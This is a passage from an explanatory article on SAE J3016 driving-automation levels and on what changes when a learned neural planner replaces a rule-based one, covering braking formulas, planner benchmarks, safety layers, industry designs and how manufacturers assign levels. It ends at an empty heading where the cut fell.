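# Responsibility and human override when a learned planner replaces a rule-based driving function, and the same questions for AI agents

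## What does a driving-automation level say, and what does it leave out?

In driving automation, a vehicle's hardware and software do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Examples range from cruise control that keeps a gap to the car ahead to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers, regulators and carmakers usually sort these systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the levels. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, wrote the current edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A level applies to one feature of a car, such as a motorway pilot or a parking function, and describes how that feature and the person using it divide the driving.

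Suppose a car has a motorway feature that steers and keeps its speed while the driver supervises. Its planner, the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres and path, uses rules and cost formulas written by engineers. The manufacturer then sends an update that replaces this planner with a neural network trained on driving data. Under the owner's manual, the driver must still watch the road.

In J3016's terms, the update may have changed nothing for the driver, because the levels describe her role and she is still the driver. In practice, the car may brake later than it used to, change lanes where it once waited, and make mistakes that she has not learned to expect.

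### Where the levels come from

In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, with its own set of levels. SAE International's task force largely adopted them, added a level for full automation and wrote supporting definitions. SAE published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. The 2016 edition had 30 pages, and the 2021 edition has 41.

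Much of J3016's growth concerns people. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), the document started as a common terminology for technical work, then took in the human roles, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centres. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee in 2021, told Brooke and Visnic of SAE's magazine, "J3016 is a convention. It could be other than it is." She added that critics could not argue about it without the language it gave them.

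The 2021 text is still the published edition in the catalogues. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent to it, and a replacement for the ISO document is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor project under the same title that began on 8 August 2023. Parts of the wording may therefore change, though no newer edition has been found so far.

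### The driving task

Everything in the scheme rests on what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, meaning the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It has six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
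6. making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

The third and fourth together make up object and event detection and response. They account for most of the difficulty of automated driving and most of the difference between the levels.

SAE International's definition of the dynamic driving task draws on an older division of driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is trip planning, which covers whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort includes deciding whether to overtake and which speed suits the traffic. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. The task includes only the tactical and operational kinds. A planner does tactical work, mainly the fifth subtask, while a single network that runs from the cameras to the steering also does operational work.

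To count as driving automation, a system must also perform its part of the driving on a sustained basis, both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control do not count, however sophisticated they are, because they intervene only for a moment. Conventional cruise control can hold a set speed for hours, but it does not respond to the car in front, so a car using it remains at Level 0.

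### What happens at the limits

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work. It can include types of road, speeds, weather, time of day, particular places and the presence of lane markings. Each feature has one domain, however many conditions it includes. The limits often reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons such as revenue or risk management.

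Fallback is the response when a feature suffers a relevant failure or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a safe stop. This safe stop is called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in the lane may be enough in some situations, but in others the car should move out of traffic.

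These are separate functions, and a system may be able to perform one without another. SAE International gives the example of a feature that does all the driving in motorway traffic jams but cannot handle a crash scene. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who performs the fallback by steering around the wreck and driving on, so the vehicle never reaches a minimal risk condition. In another example, a driverless vehicle develops a fault in a city centre, and the system performs the fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition itself by turning on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and summoning help.

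The alert in the first example is a request to intervene, a term J3016 uses only for Level 3. A Level 3 system continues driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. A Level 4 car may also prompt someone to take over, for example because the motorway is about to end, but that person can ignore the prompt and the car will stop safely on its own.

J3016 uses "failure" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. SAE International excludes passing lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that stem from the limits of its design. If the updated car's new planner misjudges a merging lorry once because of a design limit, that is not a failure under J3016. Catching the mistake is part of the driver's ordinary supervision, and she may get no alert.

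### Three roles for the person in the car

A driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time. When a Level 1 or 2 feature is on, this includes watching what the feature does and correcting it when necessary. A fallback-ready user sits in the driver's seat while a Level 3 feature is engaged. This person does not have to supervise the feature, but must be qualified to drive and able to respond to a request to intervene. A passenger has no part in operating the vehicle. One person may hold all three roles during a trip, but only one at a time.

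SAE International describes the fallback-ready user's state of mind as receptivity, in contrast to monitoring. A person can be receptive to a fire alarm without watching it all day. Likewise, a fallback-ready user should notice an alert, or the pull of the steering after a tyre bursts, without having followed the traffic. The driver of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the gap to the car ahead, must monitor both the road and the cruise control rather than wait for an alert.

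The system's design determines these roles, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

The 2021 edition also includes roles for people outside the car. Wendling described a case to Brooke and Visnic in which a driverless vehicle has to cross the centre line to pass a double-parked car, so it signals the operations centre. Even if the street, the obstacle and the vehicle's path are identical, the vehicle is Level 3 if somebody at the centre steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre on its own.

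### The six levels

SAE International sorts features by five questions: whether the system takes over either steering or speed, whether it takes over both at once, whether it also performs object and event detection and response, whether it also performs fallback, and whether it is limited to a particular domain. The second column below combines the answers to the first two questions, and the last column adds the resulting role.

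| Level | What the system steers or paces | Who completes detection and response | Who performs fallback | Domain | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Nothing on a sustained basis | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
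| 3, conditional driving automation | Steering and speed | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high driving automation | Steering and speed | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full driving automation | Steering and speed | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver support. From Level 3 up, J3016 uses the term "automated driving system" because the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. At Level 5, "unlimited" means anywhere and any time a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, so a white-out snowstorm may still stop the car.

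People most often misread the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and in 2021 Brooke and Visnic called it the most sophisticated system then available. Wendling replied that it was still Level 2. It did not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong, so the driver had to keep watching, and a camera aimed at the driver's face checked for this. By Wendling's account, a system that performs the complete task except when it makes a mistake, and so needs constant attention, is not an automated driving system.

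A Level 4 feature is guaranteed to be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without a person's help anywhere in its domain, while a Level 3 feature is not. Some Level 3 features can pull onto the shoulder by themselves when there is one, but they need the person on a bridge without a shoulder. One such situation within the domain is enough to keep the feature at Level 3.

Manoeuvre planning, the subtask that the overnight update changed, has no question of its own. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does it along with the rest of the driving task. At Level 2, the driver performs whatever the system does not, but the entries in the table are minimum capabilities, so a Level 2 feature can also plan and start a lane change, provided that the driver has to complete the detection and response. Such features exist, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes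 UN rules under which a car may drive hands-free on motorways and initiate lane changes while the driver remains responsible. A planner can therefore take on much more of the tactical work without changing the feature's level.

### What a level is not

SAE International calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names for different arrangements, like bus route numbers, and not the ranking people often take them for. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, nor does it require more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because their domain is so simple, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather has to handle far more. A proper description of a feature therefore includes its domain as well as its level.

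J3016 rules out a Level 2.5, and it rules out calling a strong Level 3 feature a "partial" Level 4, because either label would blur who is supposed to do what. The industry has taken little notice, and S&P Global writes of "Level 2+" and "L2++" as established market categories. "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus," Wendling told Brooke and Visnic. The terms do convey a difference that buyers care about, since some Level 2 features can do much more than others, but the buyer of an L2++ car is still the driver, just as she would be with a plainer Level 2 feature.

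A level doesn't indicate whether a feature is safe, either. J3016 imposes no requirements, and SAE International calls the levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". If a supposed Level 4 feature sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback, we can conclude that it is really Level 3, but not that it is unsafe or breaks a rule. A correct label is also not evidence that a feature drives well.

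A driving-automation level does not by itself determine who is liable. The same passage calls the levels "technical rather than legal", and SAE International warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have other meanings in law. S&P Global, by contrast, treats the step to Level 3 as the point beyond which the manufacturer is liable. Lawmakers can attach consequences to a level, and SAE hoped that the scheme would help them decide which systems a law covers, but any liability would then come from the law.

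Finally, a level applies to whichever driving feature is on at the time, not to the whole car. SAE International describes a hypothetical vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. All four features may share much of the same hardware and software.

### Why J3016 avoids the word "control"

SAE International strongly discourages asking whether a driver or a system, such as the updated car's new planner, is "in control". An engineer may mean a feedback loop by "control", while a lawyer may mean a person's ability to direct the vehicle, or actual physical control of it, and these do not always coincide. Saying that a driver "does not have control" can also wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car. J3016 reserves the word for steering and speed, as "lateral" and "longitudinal vehicle motion control".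 Otherwise, it describes driving in terms of who performs which part of the task.

SAE International, borrowing a rule from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, says that those who need the word anyway should first describe the system they mean. The description should cover its goals, inputs, processes and outputs as far as a human designer determined them, and beyond that the authority of the people or computers involved. The rule is useful for describing the overnight update. Engineers could point to the formula that made the old planner choose one lane over another. For the trained network, they chose the data, the training objective and the structure, but nobody wrote a formula for that choice. The driver's authority to take the wheel may be the same before and after the update.

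### How the software was made

None of the five questions is about how engineers made the software, because the committee wanted functional definitions. It defined a driving automation system as any hardware and software that can together perform part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis, which can include hand-written rules or a neural network. A Level 2 feature that uses rules is in the same row of the table as one that uses a neural network, and the updated car can stay in its row for as long as the manufacturer designs the feature for a driver who supervises.

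This is a sensible choice for a classification of roles. If the levels depended on programming technique, the committee would have to revise them whenever the technology changed, and a driver would learn less from them about what she has to do. The drawback is that a level contains no information about how often a planner errs, in which situations, or whether its mistakes resemble those of the planner before it. SAE International expects users to learn about a feature's capabilities and limitations elsewhere, for example in the owner's manual. In the car with the overnight update, the instruction to watch the road is still correct, but any description of what the old planner could not handle may be out of date.

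## What changes in the car when a learned planner takes over from written rules?

A learned planner uses a neural network instead of written formulas to work out from the traffic where the car should go. A training program adjusted the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the output was close enough to what the engineers wanted. The cameras, brakes and driver stay the same, and the planner still produces a short list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds, which a controller turns into steering and braking. Because of the change, the car makes different mistakes, and it is harder to find out why it made them.

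### How a rule-based planner works

A typical rule-based planner first uses a state machine to pick the manoeuvre. The state machine is a list of states, such as "follow the lane", "prepare a lane change" and "stop at the line", with written conditions for moving between them. For example, an engineer might write that the car may prepare a lane change only if the vehicle ahead has been well below the desired speed for five seconds and the next lane is free.

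The planner then draws up several candidate paths for that manoeuvre, and a formula scores each one. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) published one such formula in *Mosaic*. It multiplies together scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, so a zero on any of them rules the path out. It also penalises standing still. The rest of the formula is a weighted average in which time to collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2.

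Suppose that staying behind a slow lorry scores 1 for time to collision, 1 for comfort and 0.6 for progress, while overtaking it scores 0.7, 0.8 and 1. With the published weights, staying scores higher overall, by 0.86 to 0.82. If an engineer doubles the weight on progress, overtaking scores higher, by 0.87 to 0.79. Single decisions can flip like this even when the average score hardly changes. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the two main weights, the mean score over 1,118 test scenes changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100.

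Finally, a following rule sets the speed along the chosen path from the gap to the vehicle ahead.

Real designs mix these steps. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that researchers most often use for comparison. The planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes to follow instead of using a state machine for manoeuvres. It then applies a car-following rule at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and at three positions in the lane, which gives 15 candidates. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming everyone else holds their speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score. If that one would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard.

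### One braking decision, term by term

The following rule in PDM-Closed is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the difference in speed Δv:

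acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s₀ the minimum gap, T the time headway (how many seconds behind the vehicle ahead the car should stay) and b a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap s\* grows with speed, and grows further if the car is closing in on that vehicle.

Before its update, for example, the car might be driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a desired speed of 30 m/s. Another car is 30 m ahead, travelling at the same speed. The engineers have set a headway of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s².

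1. The desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 m. The last part of s\* is zero because the speeds are equal.
2. The speed term is (25/30)⁴ = 0.48.
3. The gap term is (39.5/30)² = 1.73.
4. The acceleration is 1 × (1 − 0.48 − 1.73), or about −1.2 m/s².

So the car brakes gently, and an engineer can identify the gap term as the cause. On an empty road, the first two terms would have produced an acceleration of 0.52 m/s², but the car was 9.5 m closer than its desired gap, so the gap term turned that into braking. The engineer can also work out that with a headway of 1 s, the desired gap would have been 27 m and the braking only 0.3 m/s², and that at a gap of about 55 m the car would have held its speed.

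This kind of explanation covers only the formula, not the steps before it. If the measured distance had been wrong, the explanation would still identify the gap term as the cause, and the engineer would have to look for the real fault in the perception software. Many rules also interact in a large system, so it can take a long time to trace a decision back to the written line of code that produced it.

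### How a network learns to plan

Most learned planners start by imitating people. The training data consist of recorded drives, and for each moment they contain the traffic situation and the path that the human driver then took. The network proposes a path, and a loss function measures how far it is from the human's. In its simplest form:

loss = average over all examples of the sum over t of |planned position at t − human position at t|

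Training adjusts the planner's weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss. The formula for the loss has no term for collisions, so a path that runs half a metre too far left, into a kerb, gets the same loss as one that runs half a metre too far right, into an empty lane.

Dauner and colleagues showed that a network can do well by this measure with little input. They trained a small one, PDM-Open, on about 177,000 examples, giving it only the centreline of the lane and the car's own motion over the previous two seconds. Although it had no information about other vehicles, it predicted the human path better than any of the more elaborate planners in their comparison. However, it drove badly in simulation. In one scene it started to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road.

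Small errors compound because the network's actions affect its next input. At 25 m/s, a heading error of half a degree moves the car sideways by about 0.2 m every second. After four seconds the car is nearly 0.9 m off its line, where careful human drivers seldom are, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The network's next output is therefore likely to be worse. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan test described below, notes that artificially varied training data and training in simulation did not eliminate the problem for the planners of that time.

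Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with trial and error. The network drives in a simulator, a reward formula scores the result, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In *TerraTransfer++*, a paper from the software company Applied Intuition and two Californian universities, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) had one network control every vehicle in the simulated traffic, so it practised against copies of itself. The reward was a weighted sum of terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, comfort, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic rules. Training took 96 hours on 16 processors and covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. The method is appealing because recordings contain few crashes and near misses. At American crash rates, a collision happens about once in 16,000 hours of driving.

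The reward formula looks much like the cost formula of a rule-based planner, but engineers use it only during training. In the car, the network runs alone. Anyone can read what Xiong and colleagues rewarded, but that does not explain why the network braked at a particular moment.

Both methods can produce an end-to-end network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Some of these networks let engineers inspect more of the intermediate steps than others. UniAD, a 2023 research model, has separate parts for tracking objects, mapping the road and forecasting traffic, and a person can check each part's output. Other designs go from images to a path with fewer outputs to check.

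Some recent models also produce language, for instance a sentence that says the car is slowing for a red light.

### The same braking decision in a network

Suppose the new planner comes to the same situation, 30 m behind another car at 25 m/s, and brakes as gently as the old one. If it uses UniAD's format, its output is six positions at half-second intervals. At constant speed, the last position would be 75 m ahead. With braking of 1.2 m/s², it is 69.6 m ahead, and the positions get closer together. There is no headway setting or gap term to look up.

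Engineers can still test the network by deleting the other car from the input and running it again. If the last position moves out to 75 m or beyond, the output depended on that car. They can also place that car at 40, 50 and 60 m and plot the response. Where the network has intermediate outputs, they can check whether it detected the car. These tests show how sensitive the output is in this scene, but they do not yield a rule that holds in the next one, and several causes may fit the same result. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists earlier studies that found learned planners copying the driver's previous action or relying on the car's current motion. If its own car was already slowing down, such a network might output the same six positions because of that slowing rather than because of the other car.

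A written explanation from the model would not establish why the car acted as it did. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated facts about a scene influence the path. They kept a driving network fixed and had a separate vision-language model write down facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. They then trained two added components to use these facts in choosing or producing paths, and found no detectable benefit. They also cite work on Alpamayo-R1, a model that produces reasons and a path together. In that work, small changes to the image altered the driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same. An explanation such as "slowing for the car ahead" may therefore be true of the scene without being the cause of the braking.

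Engineers also fix the two planners differently. If drivers complain that the old planner follows too closely, an engineer raises the time gap T from 1.5 to 2 seconds and can calculate the new following distance at every speed. With the new planner, the team adds examples or changes the reward, then retrains it. Retraining may change other behaviour along with the following distance.

### How well each kind drives

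Researchers compare planners in two ways. An open-loop test plays back a recording and measures how close the planner's path comes to the human driver's, but the recorded car stays on its original course whatever path the planner chooses. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive a simulated car, so its errors affect where the car goes next, as they would in real driving.

nuPlan has been the main closed-loop test for several years. It uses 15-second scenes from about 1,300 hours of real driving. Scores range from 0 to 100 and depend on progress, speed, comfort and time to collision, but causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score for a scene to zero. In one version the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in another they react to the car.

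In 2023, Dauner and colleagues compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and the results surprised many people in the field. The best purely learned planner in their comparison scored 73 with replayed traffic and 72 with reactive traffic. The rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, by then over twenty years old, scored 76 and 77, and PDM-Closed, also rule-based, scored 93 and 92. The open-loop test nearly reversed the order, with 86 for the learned PDM-Open and 42 for PDM-Closed. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned addition won that year's nuPlan competition.

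That result is now history. The table gives later Val14 scores, as reported by Le Large and colleagues and by Look.

| Planner | How it works | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best textbook planner | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Learned, by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
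| GIGAFLOW | Learned, by self-play | Not reported | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with added rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Xiong and colleagues report a score of 94.19 on the same set for their self-play network. Purely learned planners have therefore matched or passed PDM-Closed, and planners that combine learning and rules have the highest scores in the table.

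Differences of one or two points are weak evidence that one planner is better than another. All these planners received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, whereas a real car has to estimate those positions from its sensors. PDM-Closed and Mosaic each choose a path with a formula that closely resembles the test's scoring. The reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this may favour planners built on the same model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) objects that Val14 covers mostly basic driving, and that a harder set, Test14-hard, is biased against PDM-Closed because it consists of the scenes on which that planner did worst.

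On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes with obstacles such as crashed cars and jaywalkers, Le Large and colleagues measured scores of 41 for PDM-Closed, 37 for FlowDrive and 54 for Mosaic. Xiong and colleagues report 70.87 for their network and 63.66 for the best earlier imitation planner. The two sets of results may not be comparable, since even 63.66 is well above every score in the first set.

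NAVSIM, a newer test, starts from camera images and scores a planned path over four seconds. Its second version, according to *SimWAM* (2026), multiplies four checks (collisions, drivable area, direction, traffic lights) by a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. On the ordinary set of 12,146 scenes, *OSWAM* (2026) reports 90.3 for its learned planner, the same score as the human drivers in the recordings. The equal scores do not show that the planner drives as well as a person, because the human drivers lost points mainly on progress and comfort, and the test covers only a few seconds from a starting position chosen by a human.

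The harder set, navhard, adds a second stage in which the planner must continue from a shifted position where the human driver never was. Scores drop sharply there. *SV-WAM* (2026) attributes this to the demand for reactive behaviour, and compounding errors would also appear there. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, their own planner scores highest among the camera-based planners, at 59.4.

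Look's experiment comes closest to the overnight update. He replaced only UniAD's learned planner, trying sixteen textbook planners in its place, so all of them worked from the same imperfect perception of the road. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images, nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

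The two planners also failed in different situations. When a stationary car was in the way, the learned planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenes and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. When another car steered towards them, the textbook planner had no advantage, because it relied on forecasts that did not include the turn. In some of those scenes, the learned planner's faster driving had already taken it past the danger. The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed 31 of these, and Look attributes those 31 crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault.

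UniAD is an old model for this field. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes, higher than Look's best planner. Xiong and colleagues report about 55 for their camera-based network, but they used a different scoring setup and adapted the network with images rendered from the test scenes. They also found a weakness in the test, which is that in its most extreme scenes, a program that only accelerates straight ahead beat every planner that reacted to traffic.

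The driver of the updated car cannot tell from the type of planner whether the car has become safer, because a good learned planner outperforms a simple set of rules but a mediocre one does worse than a good set of rules. She should expect the difficult situations to be different from those before the update.

### What a safety layer can and cannot catch

Many developers combine the two approaches by having a network propose a path and a separate check accept or reject it. In Mosaic, the check assumes that other vehicles will hold their speed and direction for two seconds, and rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision. If both planners' paths fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², which happened in 0.12% of time steps.

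Le Large and colleagues ran Mosaic on the 1,118 scenes with and without the check. The car caused 40 collisions without it and 16 with it. The two planners caused 25 each when run alone with their original built-in checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. By the team's own analysis, ten of the 16 remaining collisions were due to faults in the test, such as scenes that begin when a crash is already unavoidable, and two were the other vehicle's fault. The last four came from perception noise and the constant-speed forecast, which are weaknesses of the check itself.

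The check also makes part of the system traceable again, because an engineer can say exactly why it rejected a path, though not why the network proposed it. Jain and colleagues built a similar filter that removes or shortens paths contradicting the stated facts, so every intervention has a known reason. The filter's effect on driving is less clear. It gained 2.4 points on navhard, but its advantage over a control that changed the same scenes without using the facts was within the statistical uncertainty.

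In the braking example, a two-second check would not intervene at first, because the two cars are travelling at the same speed and a constant-speed forecast contains no collision, whatever the gap. If the planner has learned to follow at 15 m instead of 40 m, the check accepts this. If the car ahead then brakes at 6 m/s² and the planner proposes to hold its speed, the check first predicts a collision one second later, when the gap is 12 m. Full braking from that moment would stop the car with about 3 m to spare, but a half-second delay in the brakes would cause a crash. The check turns a probable crash into a near miss, but the planner still follows too closely.

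A check also cannot react to what the perception software missed, unless it has its own sensors. The language model in Jain and colleagues' experiment overlooked about a third of the red lights in real images, and a filter that relies on the model's output will let the car through those lights. A check can also reject good paths. When Jain and colleagues limited how far the car could travel based on the stated free distance, the score on NAVSIM's ordinary scenes fell from 90.2 to 88.2.

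*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) cautions that a test score for a planner with such corrections reflects both the network and the corrections, so it does not show how good the network is alone. Similarly, if an update to a car on the road replaces the planner but keeps the safety layer, a good record may be due in large part to the safety layer.

### What carmakers and robotaxi companies use

The best-known case of such an update is Tesla's. According to the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for city streets. At an earlier demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that version 11 had code for roundabouts and that version 12 had no line of code defining what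 a roundabout is. These are the company's own descriptions. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the change at a conference by saying that the modular approach had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Tesla replaced its hand-written rules in stages. According to Fortune (2025), it moved to a fully end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024, partway through version 12.5 and months after the change for city driving. For most of that year, a driver with "version 12" could have had a learned planner in town and hand-written rules on the motorway.

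Wayve, a British developer, trains one foundation model (a large general-purpose network) for the whole driving task. According to Understanding AI, the company argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

Nvidia's announcement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes an end-to-end network for the core driving, combined with a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. Nvidia states elsewhere that the redundancy extends to sensing, planning and execution. If correct, this would address the problem of a check that shares the planner's blind spots. On an undated partner page, Nvidia says that what it calls "Level 2++" driving will launch in the CLA "later this year". *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, written by Soares for Nvidia, describes the same pairing in the new S-Class, which the companies intend to use later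 as a robotaxi.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng says that its VLA 2.0 model goes directly from vision to driving decisions, whereas earlier models of this type turned what the cameras recorded into language and then turned the language into actions. XPeng claims that removing the language step makes the model faster and improves driving efficiency by 23%. Given the findings of Jain and colleagues, anyone investigating a decision may lose little, since the language was not reliable evidence of the cause. Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* reports that the company planned to start sending VLA 2.0 to customers in late March 2026. XPeng also uses the model in a robotaxi, and S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* reports that pilot operations are planned for 2026.

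Waymo, whose taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, argues against relying on a single network. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since newer competitors are pursuing the simpler design. Waymo's own planner is also learned. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that the company trains end to end and improves by reinforcement learning in simulation. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which other software can check.

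A separate layer then checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic law, but also describes it as AI-based and using techniques from reinforcement learning. When a fixed formula rejects a path, engineers can read the reason in the formula. If a neural network contributed to the rejection, they have the same difficulty explaining the rejection as explaining the path.

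## Does the level change when the planner is replaced?

Replacing the planner does not by itself change a feature's level. Under J3016, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and the manufacturer assigns them. A level reflects design intent, which is the division of roles that the manufacturer designed the feature for and describes to users. In the car with the overnight update, the manufacturer still intends the motorway feature for a driver who watches the road, so the feature stays at Level 2.

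This rule becomes harder to accept as planners improve. A manufacturer could refine the software until the car handled almost every trip without help, and the car would remain at Level 2 if the manufacturer kept telling drivers to watch the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) faced a version of this problem when Tesla began trying out a city-driving feature in 2020.

### How a manufacturer assigns a level

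SAE International provides a flow diagram that leads from the five questions to a level, and cautions that nobody can derive the answers from observation. A passenger could watch the updated car steer, brake and change lanes for a week without learning whether the manufacturer relies on the driver to catch a lorry that the system misses. That reliance is the difference between Level 2 and Level 3. The manufacturer knows the answer from its own design and testing. The roles follow from the design "in combination with the instructions provided to the user".

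Poor performance therefore does not automatically lower a feature's level. A Level 5 feature that comes to a road it cannot drive on is still Level 5. SAE International applies the same reasoning to prototypes. A Level 4 feature in development is already Level 4 while a test driver supervises it on public roads, because its level depends on what the company intends the production version to do. Exceeding the capabilities listed for a level does not raise the level either, since those capabilities are minimums.

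J3016 calls the combination of a level and an operational design domain a usage specification, which covers part of what an update can change. For example, an update that extends a motorway feature to city streets changes the usage specification, even though the level may stay the same.

### Five changes and their effect on the level

The table applies the five questions to five changes. It combines the two questions about steering and speed.

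| Feature after the change | Sustained steering and speed | Who completes detection and response | Who performs fallback | Domain | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway assistant with a learned planner and the same instructions | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | 2, as before |
| Motorway assistant whose new planner also handles city junctions, with a driver who must still watch | System | Driver | Driver | Limited, but larger | 2, as before |
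| Motorway assistant with the old software, whose maker now tells users they need not watch | System | System, according to the maker | User, if she must respond to alerts | Limited | At least 3, as claimed |
| Driverless service that sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback | System | System | Remote person, at times | Limited | 3 |
| Emergency braking with a learned model | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

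When the maker changes only the instructions, the user's role changes but the software does not. A user who no longer has to watch is at most a fallback-ready user. But a motorway assistant built for a supervising driver may be unable to do what Level 3 requires, such as refusing to operate outside its domain. J3016 bases the roles on both design and instructions, and in that case the two contradict each other because the maker has claimed Level 3 without building it.

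The driverless service shows how a new planner could indirectly lower a feature's level. Earlier editions of J3016 allowed only Levels 4 and 5 for vehicles designed solely for driverless operation. The 2021 edition also allows Level 3, provided that a remote person can respond both to the system's requests and to evident failures. An operator's old planner might have pulled over by itself at crash scenes, while the new one stops in the lane and waits for an employee to drive the car past remotely. If the operator makes this part of the service, the feature becomes Level 3.

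This is consistent with the rule that a shortfall does not lower a level. The Level 5 feature on the impossible road fell short of its design, whereas the taxi operator built a person into the design. An outsider would probably need the operator's procedures and logs to tell which had happened.

Using a learned model for emergency braking does not give it a level, because the intervention is still brief rather than sustained. In a driverless car, however, emergency braking is part of the automated driving system, which does have a level, so a new braking model would change that system.

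### City driving with a supervising driver

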